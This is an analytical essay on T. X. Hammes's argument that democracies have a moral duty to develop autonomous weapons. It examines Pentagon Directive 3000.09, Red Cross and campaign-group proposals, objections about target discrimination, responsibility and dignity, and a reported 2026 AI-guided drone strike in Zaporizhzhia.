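# T. X. Hammes's argument that autonomous weapons are the moral choice

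## Hammes and the dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Lawyers and diplomats often call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. Some of these weapons have been in service for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and ships, and governments have debated for more than ten years whether international law should forbid or limit the newer kinds. Much of that debate is about whether an army may use them at all. In the autumn of 2023 T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine Corps colonel, argued that democracies have a moral duty to develop autonomous weapons, field them and, if necessary, use them. He made the argument in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, a short essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

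Hammes argues chiefly from military necessity: a government that sends its citizens to war without the weapons to win does them a grave wrong. Other defenders of autonomous weapons argue instead that machines will distinguish soldiers from civilians more reliably than tired or angry people do. Hammes says much less about this, and either claim could be true without the other.

Hammes served thirty years in the Marines. He commanded an infantry battalion, an intelligence battalion and the Chemical Biological Response Force, and took part in operations in Somalia and Iraq, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the part of the US National Defense University he joined in June 2009. He holds an Oxford doctorate in modern history, has written three books, and is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council. For about a decade he has argued that large numbers of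 cheap weapons will beat small numbers of expensive ones. *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (Outzen, 2024) quotes him as saying that "small, smart, and many" can overcome "few and exquisite". He recalled that in 2016 younger officers understood the idea and senior ones mostly did not.

In the same interview, Hammes compared the cost of the F-35 fighter with that of the Valkyrie, a jet drone. He put the lifetime running cost of one F-35 at more than $360 million, added that only 28 percent of the fleet is fully mission capable, and concluded that the United States spends about $1.4 billion for each F-35 that is ready for every mission. A Valkyrie costs about $4 million, so the same money would buy hundreds. However, Hammes assumes 8,000 flight hours at $30,000 an hour, which comes to $240 million, not $360 million, and he compares the fighter's running costs with the drone's purchase price.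 Correcting the multiplication still leaves more than two hundred drones for each ready fighter, though the arithmetic does not show whether they could do an F-35's work. The example does explain how his thesis about cost became a thesis about autonomy, because a force that launches tens of thousands of drones a month, Hammes told Outzen, has a growing need for drones that guide themselves.

### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the loop

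The definition at the start follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Under the same policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends at one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if the two share most of their parts. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their own after launch, count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the seeker will probably find only the chosen target in view when it switches on. In that case the label depends on tactics as well as hardware, and Hammes is right that the border between the two categories is less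 clear than their names suggest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization behind the Geneva Conventions, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the Pentagon. But in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC counts contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a footstep sets them off with no further human decision. The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. In July 2026, Tan still complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what the term means.

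Public debate mostly uses different terms, which the campaign group Human Rights Watch defined in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched them to the Pentagon's terms. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. The group's example is the armed drone of that time. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode, which the operator switches on when more missiles are coming than a person could track. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input or interaction. The Israeli Harpy drone comes close. Before launch, its crew programs it to fly to an area and use electromagnetic sensors to hunt for a class of targets there.

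Only the first category matches the directive's semi-autonomous weapons. The other two are autonomous, so an autonomous weapon can still have a human supervisor. Taken literally, the third definition fits almost nothing, since somebody programmed and launched the Harpy. Hammes prefers to say of such weapons that a "human starts the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) recognizes that the loop appeals to people because it describes the human role simply, but questions the comfort they take from being in or on it.

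### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive dates from 2012. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the January 2023 version, which was in force when Hammes wrote. A 2026 order has since marked that version for revision. A Department of Defense official described the 2023 text as "a clarification, not a major change".

Its central rule requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Outside a few defensive and non-lethal uses, most autonomous weapons must also pass a special review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for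 acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

The first review covers the design and the plans. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for more input. They must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, the armed service must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

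The senior review is not required for purely semi-autonomous weapons, supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, or autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Phalanx is exempt because it belongs to the second group. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that attack people, but none of the exemptions covers them, so they need the review unless the deputy secretary waives it.

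The directive also does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officials, believe it does. Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the document, that the drafters left it out on purpose, and that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The firm US commitment to a human in the loop applies to nuclear weapons and comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Hammes avoids the common mistake and reads the directive's phrase about human judgment as permission to use autonomous weapons. He complains that the approval process will be slow.

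Horowitz uses an imagined air-to-air missile to illustrate what "appropriate" judgment could mean. A commander authorizes the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for a target with a computer-vision program and can no longer be contacted by radio or recalled. Horowitz thinks these two human decisions are enough and leave an accountable person in charge, much as with today's radar-guided missiles. He concedes that the case is harder on the ground, where an autonomous tank would face a much wider variety of situations and targets.

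Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that the directive's wording recognizes the value of human judgment but faulted the revision for leaving old ambiguities in place. The criticism is partly fair, since the glossary has no entry for "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the vagueness also has a purpose, because one standard has to cover a ship's gun, a missile and a tank. The standard cannot settle whether a judgment about a class of targets, made before launch, can replace a judgment about the particular target the weapon hits. The ICRC objects on this point, arguing that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

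### What the opponents ask for

Hammes describes his opponents as an "anti-autonomy coalition" that considers autonomous weapons immoral. That was a reasonable description of the movement when it began. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. A few months later it helped launch the international coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. RTTNews' *Global campaign to stop killer robots launched* reported that the coalition wanted a "preemptive and comprehensive ban".

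The coalition has more than 300 member organizations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and now asks for something narrower than it used to. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes a treaty with two prohibitions. The first would ban weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", for instance because nobody can limit where or how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during the mission without human approval. The second would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under human control, because, the coalition argues, a machine that processes people as sensor data treats them as objects. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules requiring users to understand both the weapon and the setting in which they use it. Diplomats call this the "two-tier" approach, and Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems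 to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) endorsed it by that name. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots*, a page for soldiers, adds that the coalition does not oppose military uses of AI or robotics in general.

The ICRC has a similar structure in mind. It wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable ones, whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, a group likely to include many weapons that rely on machine learning;
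- those that target people directly.

It proposes limits for everything else. The weapons should attack only things that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. Their operating time, area and number of attacks should be limited, and they should operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person should be able to supervise them and switch them off as far as that is feasible, and where it is not, they should destroy or disable themselves.

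The phrase "by nature" covers objects such as tanks, which remain military whatever their crews are doing. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying passengers, and a weapon that recognizes buses by their shape would miss the change. People's status can change even faster, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded is no longer a lawful target. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty clauses on both points because the negotiators' draft contained neither. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks in Geneva, would prohibit weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and would limit the rest to military objectives by nature.

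Some people still want a total ban. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argues for one in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, and the coalition's page for soldiers carries an open letter by John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel, against any weapon that autonomously decides to apply violent force. But the best-known institutional demand is the joint appeal for new rules by the UN and the Red Cross. When they renewed it in August 2026, Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that it stopped short of a blanket ban.

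Hammes rejects treaties that "prohibit or heavily restrict" these weapons without separating the two, but the difference matters for judging his argument. The ICRC's proposed rules might well allow a torpedo that seeks out warships, or a Harpy that hunts radars in an area without civilians, with limits on its range and flight time. They would prohibit a small drone that finds and kills infantrymen on its own, however well it worked. Much of what Hammes wants democracies to have would therefore be restricted but not prohibited, and the sharpest disagreement is over weapons that hunt people.

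### What prompted the essay

Hammes opens with a speech that Hicks, the official who had approved the revised directive seven months before, gave to a defense industry conference in Washington on 28 August 2023. She announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough that their owner can afford to lose them, within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Bertuca (2023), in *DOD reveals new initiative to rapidly mass-produce autonomous weapon systems*, reported that she wanted the arsenal to be "small, smart, cheap and many", which is Hammes's own slogan with one word added. *Move Fast and Scale*, a later inside account by Hicks and Sherman, also describes a wider purpose, which was to show that the Pentagon could carry new technology from prototype to mass production, the step at which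 promising projects kept failing.

Hammes takes the speech as an argument that the United States must field autonomous weapons. The passage he quotes is about autonomous "systems", which may fly or sail themselves without choosing what to attack. When Hicks described the program again a week later, in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), her examples included floating sensor pods, ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead, and flocks of aircraft on "a range of missions". Bertuca's headline and the Washington Examiner's, *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023), also described the systems as weapons. Still, Hicks's speech supports Hammes's case for cheap machines in large numbers better than his case for machines that select their own targets.

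His example of the second case was the war in Ukraine, which he had already examined in an Atlantic Council paper in April 2023. Both armies were flying hundreds of drones at a time. Ukraine had ordered 200,000 for delivery that year and had trained 10,000 pilots. Both sides were also jamming the radio links between drones and pilots, and Ukraine was responding with drones that could do more on their own. Horowitz cites this jamming as one reason the Pentagon thought its directive needed an update.

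The essay came out between the speech and 2 November 2023, when the National Defense University reposted the essay's opening under the title *Autonomous Weapons are the Moral Choice*. It probably appeared between mid-October and 2 November, because the newest item in the Atlantic Council's list of further reading below the essay dates from 13 October.

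## Hammes's case, step by step

Hammes had worked out the practical half of his case five years earlier, in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018). He was responding to a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill US senators and university students. The film was by the Future of Life Institute, which wants to ban autonomous weapons. Hammes found it hyperbolic and thought it mistakenly treated such weapons as new, when only the public's awareness of them was. Armed forces had owned them for decades, so he wanted to discuss how to use them well.

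### Setting limits before launch

The 2018 argument starts from how little time a ship's crew has to respond to an attack. A person in the loop must read what the machine presents, judge it and approve the attack, and even an operator who accepts every recommendation slows the response. When several missiles arrive at once, some of them faster than sound, one may hit the ship before the operator has finished. A person on the loop, who supervises the weapon and can veto its actions, does not slow it down, but those actions happen too fast to follow, so a veto will often come too late. Hammes points out that the US Navy accepted this some thirty years before he wrote, when it gave an autonomous mode to guns such as the Phalanx and to Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends many of its warships.

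Hammes argues that if people can't keep up during an attack, they have to contribute beforehand. He calls this "human starts the loop", a phrase he prefers to Human Rights Watch's "human out of the loop", which he considers "frankly a bad definition". Even a land mine fits his phrase, since designers choose the weight that sets it off and soldiers choose where to bury it. An anti-tank mine that only a heavy vehicle can trigger contains a crude rule about targets. A smart sea mine applies a finer rule, comparing the sound, magnetism and pressure of a passing ship with the signature of one type of target. Hammes thought the AI of 2018 could already draw much finer distinctions.

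Hammes counts Aegis among the weapons in which a human only starts the loop, but he also notes that its crew watches it and will step in if it seems to malfunction. By Human Rights Watch's definitions, that makes Aegis a weapon with a human on the loop. Aegis therefore fits both categories, which exposes a gap in the argument from speed. A crew can set limits before launch and stay ready to intervene afterwards, and a veto that often comes late still prevents some mistakes. Speed is a reason to set the limits carefully, but not much of a reason to give up supervision, which becomes impossible only when the operator loses contact with the weapon. Hammes expects that to happen often with future weapons.

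Hammes ends the essay, which also appears on the Australian Army website The Cove, by calling for separate guidance for each conflict, because terrain, weather, opponents, politics and rules of engagement differ. The military would test this guidance in simulations and exercises. An Aegis ship in the confined Persian Gulf needs different settings from one far out in the Pacific that faces a possible Chinese attack, and the Pacific ship needs new settings if it sails closer to China's coast. Aegis crews already choose such settings before they deploy. Hammes proposes their routine as a first template for other autonomous weapons, with regular updates as crews gain experience.

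Hammes thinks offensive weapons need the same treatment. If a weapon will be out of contact when it finds a target, someone has to decide in advance how much agreement among its sensors is enough for an attack. He doubts that anyone can draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons. A missile that destroys a target 100 miles away counts as defensive, and he asks why a smart weapon that destroys the same target in port or at its home airfield should count as offensive. Operators would also need training in when they may switch a weapon to autonomous mode, when to switch it back, and which signs mean the situation has changed. Hammes then asks how these weapons alter a commander's responsibility for what happens after launch, but leaves the question open.

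All this work would produce "reasonable confidence" that the weapons stay within their limits, a sensible and fairly modest goal. Hammes's technical evidence is weaker. He cites a $2,499 commercial drone that could follow a person around trees and buildings, and a $700 camera, light enough for a small drone, that helps to identify objects by the light they reflect. These products showed that machines could recognize things cheaply. But a drone can follow a man without being able to tell whether he is a soldier, and it would need to tell in order to obey a limit on whom it may attack.

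### Answering the objections

Hammes makes two arguments in his 2023 Atlantic Council essay but does not separate them. The defensive argument is that the moral objections to autonomous weapons fail. If it succeeds, democracies are morally permitted to use the weapons. He also needs the positive argument to show that they are morally required to.

On responsibility, Hammes uses a Red Cross explainer to make his case. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, writes that investigators normally look to the person who fired the weapon and the commander who gave the order, then asks who will explain why an autonomous weapon struck a civilian bus. Hammes replies that the same people would, because commanders answer for their forces, operators answer for their weapons, and a human operator has to activate each autonomous weapon.

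Hammes quotes Davison accurately, but Davison's "normally" introduces a contrast, and Hammes uses the first half of it to answer the second. His reply settles whom investigators should question, but not Davison's doubts about whether those people could explain the strike or whether a court could convict them for it. In 2018 Hammes had treated the commander's responsibility as unresolved. By 2023 he considers it settled, and the only reason he gives is the ordinary military rule.

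According to the objection from dignity, a machine kills without deliberation, so the death is arbitrary. Hammes finds it hard to see how a person killed by an autonomous weapon, by mistake or on purpose, dies with any less dignity than a person killed by a soldier. He writes that soldiers have often fired out of fatigue, anger or prejudice, that people have often chosen indiscriminate weapons, and that people will also program and launch the autonomous ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines that human killing in war is usually considered and respectful, but it will not persuade critics who object to the machine's part in the decision, however well or badly people behave. Hammes has a stronger reply to a third complaint, that autonomous weapons restrict freedom and cause suffering. He answers that all weapons do, and a complaint that applies equally to rifles is no reason to object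 to autonomous weapons in particular.

His last defensive point is that autonomous weapons have precedents. The United States has had fully autonomous weapons since at least 1979, when it fielded the Captor, a mine that holds a torpedo on the seabed and releases it when sensors confirm that a designated target is in range. Hammes also cites the Quickstrike sea mine, homing torpedoes, anti-ship missiles and the Harpy loitering munition, which more than ten countries operate. Many newer loitering munitions still need a person to choose the target, but he considers them "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy".

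The list shows that autonomy is not new, and anyone who opposes every autonomous weapon has to address the Captor. But it gives weaker support to the weapons now in dispute. Nearly every weapon on it is aimed at submarines, ships, radars or aircraft, and Davison notes that armed forces have generally used such weapons against clear military targets, with few civilians nearby and under close supervision. The obvious exception is the anti-personnel mine. It is the only weapon on the list that routinely kills individual people without any further human decision, and most governments have banned it. Hammes mentions the ban and observes that some forces still use the mines, but that doesn't show that using them is right.

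### The duty to provide the weapons to win

The positive argument runs through the second half of the essay. Put in order, and with labels that Hammes does not use, it goes roughly like this:

1. Drones have become essential in Ukraine, and both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. (Factual)
2. Jamming leads in the end to full autonomy, because an autonomous drone needs neither a pilot's signal nor GPS. (Factual, a forecast)
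3. Modern factories could soon put thousands of drones in the air at once, and only autonomy makes it possible to use so many. (Factual, a forecast)
4. A country that does without autonomous weapons in a major conventional war will suffer many deaths, military and civilian, and may lose. (Factual, a forecast)
5. In such a war the question is how best to protect thousands of people while achieving the war's aims, and no longer what happens to a single target. (Moral)
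6. A state that chooses war and sacrifices its citizens owes them "the weapons to win". (Moral)
7. Therefore the United States and other democracies must develop autonomous weapons, field them and, if necessary, use them. (Moral, the conclusion)

He also dismisses the alternative of a treaty, on the ground that past bans only briefly slowed effective weapons.

The second and third premises, like his reading of Hicks's speech, don't clearly distinguish drones that fly themselves from drones that choose what to attack. Jamming and large numbers of drones are most directly reasons to automate flying. Thousands of drones could steer themselves to an area while people chose the targets, and a drone could lose its radio link after a pilot had picked its target. Both would be semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's policy. Hammes also reports that Ukrainian pilots were getting around the jamming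 by flying lower and looking for gaps in it, so autonomy was one remedy among several. To justify weapons that choose their own targets, he needs cases in which the link fails before anyone can choose, or in which targets appear faster than people can approve them. The 2018 essay makes an argument of the second kind, about missile defense, and the 2023 essay would be stronger if he had repeated it and shown that it applies to drones.

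Premise six is the moral center of the essay, but it is too broad. Few people would say that a government owes its soldiers nerve agents, even if a nerve agent would win the war. The duty needs conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists those that philosophers usually apply to conduct in war. Fighters must distinguish military objectives from civilians and intentionally attack only the former. The harm they foresee but do not intend must be proportionate to the military advantage. They must also use the least harmful means feasible. Philosophers call this last condition necessity. It is stricter than the military necessity Hammes relies on, because it rules out even a war-winning weapon when another weapon would win with less harm.

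The conclusion that autonomous weapons are "morally imperative" therefore follows only if the country needs autonomy to win, its war is just, and the weapons do not cause disproportionate harm. Hammes argues for the first condition, with the gap just described. He assumes the second. He does mention Ukraine, whose people face murder, rape and kidnapping by Russian forces, and it is hard to find a clearer case of a just defense. But his conclusion covers "the United States and other democratic nations", and democracies sometimes fight unjust wars. A Russian official could also repeat premise six word for word about Russian conscripts, even though a government fighting an unjust war can best protect its soldiers by ending it. Hammes would surely reject the official's argument, but he can do so only by adding that the war must be just. The duty would then no longer apply to democracies simply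 because they are democracies.

Hammes argues for only part of the third condition. He counts the deaths, including civilian deaths, that might follow from fighting without autonomous weapons, a valid consideration that opponents sometimes omit. However, he does not estimate how many civilians the weapons themselves would kill, so the two death tolls cannot be compared.

The conclusion does include the qualifier "if necessary", and developing, fielding and using autonomous weapons each need a different amount of support. A government can have good reason to develop a weapon it only might need, since it can't wait until the day of an invasion to start. Fielding the weapon takes a stronger case, and using it takes all three conditions. Hammes's evidence supports development best.

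The philosopher Erich Riesen reached a similar but more conditional position in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones, that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. If the military action is just, and drones can replace crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability, the military has a duty to use drones. Strawser refused to extend this to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them outweighed it. Riesen does extend it, and adds psychological harm and guilt to the risks that a state should spare its soldiers. But he requires the weapons to follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average, and he sets aside arms races and relative military strength, which make up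 most of Hammes's case. Even then, he concludes only that states should continue research and not ban the weapons now.

Hammes appeals to the same duty in passing when he complains that Directive 3000.09 never mentions a moral imperative to protect US troops. If he built on it, he could defend autonomous weapons without predicting who will win the next war. He would then need evidence on how well the weapons distinguish combatants from civilians to meet Riesen's condition about the laws of war.

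### What Hammes claims about discrimination

Hammes's only direct claim that autonomy spares civilians is about mines. An older mine explodes no matter who or what triggers it. A smart mine such as the Quickstrike "attempts to discriminate between combatants and noncombatants", so Hammes thinks it is "fair to assume" that smart mines are less likely to hurt noncombatants than older ones, a conclusion he had drawn in 2018 without the word "assume".

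The inference is reasonable if the number of mines and their location stay the same, because mines that let some ships pass should sink fewer of the wrong ones. Total harm could still rise if a navy trusted smart mines enough to lay them in busier shipping lanes. More importantly, Hammes compares one machine with another, which doesn't show whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians better than a soldier can. Telling one type of ship from another, which is all a sea mine has to do, is also an easier task. Hammes gives no error rates for smart mines, old mines, other autonomous weapons or soldiers.

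Hammes never says that machines are more discriminate than people, though readers could easily infer it by combining the smart mine with his remark about tired, angry and prejudiced soldiers. That remark is part of his answer on dignity, and bad human conduct does not by itself make a machine accurate. Others do claim that machines are more discriminate, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Riesen cites in the Blog of the APA. Hammes's later work doesn't supply the missing figures either. *The Changing Character of Warfare* (Hammes 2026), a set of lecture slides without a moral argument, gives one attack drone a hit rate of 70 percent over 1,000 missions, but that rate doesn't show how often the drone hit the wrong thing.

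### The exception for deliberate strikes

In the Atlantic Council essay, Hammes writes that it was "both reasonable and ethical" to refuse autonomous weapons during the decades the United States spent using drones to hunt and kill particular individuals. Those missions took days or weeks to develop, operators controlled each drone closely, analysts had time to evaluate the plan, and senior officers made the final decision, usually after consulting lawyers. Under such conditions, he writes, refusing autonomous weapons will continue to be right.

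The exception is probably the best evidence of how Hammes's argument works. The simplest reading is that he values human judgment when there is time for it and accepts autonomy when the enemy leaves no time. He doesn't say that machines generally choose targets better than people, and if he believed it, he would have to recommend them for these strikes too. He might think that machines choose better than a frightened soldier with two seconds to decide and worse than a room of analysts and lawyers, which would be consistent, but he doesn't say that either.

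In 2018 Hammes wrote that when operators have "minutes to hours" to decide, a human in the loop is the only acceptable system. The exception in his 2023 essay describes missions of days or weeks, and contrasts them with a war in which armies no longer have "the luxury of debating the impact on a single target". If a drone crew in a major war had twenty minutes to consider a suspected command post, the 2018 rule would require the crew's approval for a strike, but it is unclear whether the 2023 essay would. The same uncertainty would apply to many decisions in a large war, including some that involve people in towns.

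Hammes's purpose also changed between the essays. In 2018 he saw the ethical task as studying, testing and refining the limits before launch, and he cited smart sea mines as weapons that already complied with Pentagon policy. By 2023 he was concerned that the policy lacked urgency, and he no longer proposed testing for each conflict. He discussed the essay on 17 November 2023 in a half-hour podcast, Tim Ventura Interviews' *Thomas Hammes* (2023). The episode's description also lists autonomous helicopters and his 2019 book *Deglobalization and International Security*, on technology and the defense supply chain, but no further moral argument.

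The two positions are compatible if a military can test quickly, but they conflict when proper testing would take longer than the war allows. Hammes does not say which should take priority in that case.

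## Moral objections: wrong targets, responsibility and dignity

Hammes never argues that machines choose targets better than soldiers do. Other people argue this, and his conclusion would be much easier to defend if they were right, because a weapon that kills fewer civilians is worth having even in a war that an army could win without it.

### Choosing the right target

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that engineers can build a weapon without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgment. He proposed storing the laws of war in the weapon's long-term memory and requiring "two-key" permission to override them. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2021 that autonomous functions in navigation, target identification and guidance had made guided weapons far more accurate than earlier unguided ones. Kevin Jon Heller drew on both men in *The Concept of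 “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a long legal defense of autonomous weapons. He thought it was only a matter of time before they obeyed international humanitarian law better than soldiers ever had.

Work's argument is mostly about hitting the aim point, but a missile that lands exactly on the wrong house is accurate without being discriminate. Heller cites one estimate that attributes 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification, and another that attributes half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it. Better guidance would not have saved those people, though better recognition of targets might have.

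Heller thinks machines can identify lawful targets, because the law of war depends mostly on visible things. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and a soldier who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Human Rights Watch objected in 2012 that a machine can't judge a person's intentions, and Heller replies that it usually doesn't have to. He allows exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His reply supports Hammes's argument, which is about large conventional wars in which most enemy fighters wear uniforms. It applies much less well to insurgents who dress like civilians.

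The evidence that machines recognize things well enough is thin. Heller cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a scanner whose maker said it spotted weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025) call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They traced the scanner figure to a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, with its smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool the camera.

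Heller's reply to them, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion. It puts more weight on the condition that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state proves that the weapon can obey the law there at least as well as human soldiers. Hammes doesn't come close to meeting this standard, since he gives no error rates.

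Governments may also struggle to make the comparison Heller requires. The legal scholar Marta Bo, another critic in the same exchange, objected that statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking. Heller answered with psychological studies of decision-making and data on how accurately soldiers shoot. But a record of missed shots doesn't show how often soldiers aimed at the wrong person, so the data needed for the human half of the comparison is mostly missing.

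Ray Ramos described making one such error in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

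A supporter of autonomous weapons could easily use this story against Ramos. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform a person's decision, not replace it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos believes telling these apart takes judgment, which more data and computing power will not supply. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

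The firefight shows that a skilled leader with good information can be wrong, but it is no evidence that a machine would have done worse. The example of the child by the road is a better argument, although it depends on a claim about what computers can never do, and such claims have often been wrong. In practice, Ramos and Heller hold similar positions. Heller expects machines to outperform soldiers first in the air and at sea, and says they may take decades to do so in close fighting in dense cities, or may never manage it. Hammes has in mind an intermediate case, a front line that most civilians have fled, where nearly everyone in view is a soldier but some are wounded or trying to surrender.

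People have also failed in the easier settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, the system Hammes cites as a model, and Heller notes that its operators ignored information from Aegis that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Keeping a human in the loop helps prevent such errors only if that person uses the correct information the system provides.

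### Fewer errors, more wrong strikes

A state that met Heller's condition could still end up killing more civilians. In an invented example, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and choose the wrong target in 5 percent of them, which makes 50 wrong strikes. Their army then switches to autonomous drones that err only 2 percent of the time, but because the drones are cheap, it carries out 10,000 attacks, which makes 200 wrong strikes. The drones are more discriminate than the soldiers, yet the number of wrong strikes has quadrupled. To keep it at 50, the drones' error rate would have to fall to 0.5 percent.

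A defender of the drones can answer that they also hit 9,800 correct targets, against the soldiers' 950. If the army had wanted only those 950, the drones could have hit them in about 970 attacks, with some 19 wrong strikes, which would have been a real gain for civilians. So the effect on civilians depends heavily on whether the army keeps its old target list or writes a longer one. A longer list might be justified if it ended the war sooner. But Hammes wants autonomy because it makes very large numbers of drones usable, so he can't assume the list will stay short. Heller ought to ask states for an estimate of total harm as well as a comparison of error rates, since he wants as few civilian casualties as possible.

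Schwarz and Renic call this danger systematic killing. They fear that misconduct or worse can follow when an efficient, anonymous process takes over from individual people. Their example is Project Maven, a US program that uses AI to find and propose targets. A person still approves each one, but Schwarz and Renic quote a press account in which operators could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" Volume is therefore a problem even when a person approves every target. Heller replies that trusting a machine too much is harmful only if its recommendations are inaccurate. That is true of any single recommendation, but an accurate system that produces ten times as many can still do more harm.

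### Who answers for Zaporizhzhia

On responsibility, Hammes says that operators and commanders answer for an autonomous weapon as they would for any other. A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is a good test of this claim. A Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station and killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone toward that station, and software trained to recognize propane tanks selected the target on the final stretch. The drone never reached the target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reported that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew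 up near people sheltering below.

Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), lists the good reasons investigators had to think that nobody was flying the drone that killed the three people. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and this one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. These had no encryption, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code that showed which kinds of target they would attack.

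All these reports are based on a single New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in the case. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but that doesn't establish what they did. Meduza also notes that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. The account is still plausible, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive a pilot's commands by radio.

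Whether Hammes's answer works here depends on what "responsible" means. A commander has a duty to answer for what his unit does, even when he meant no harm. Ramos immediately told his superior that the order to fire was his decision and his responsibility, though his mistake was not a war crime. In the same sense, the Russian commander who sent the drones is responsible for three deaths, regardless of what the software selected, and his army can discipline him if it chooses to.

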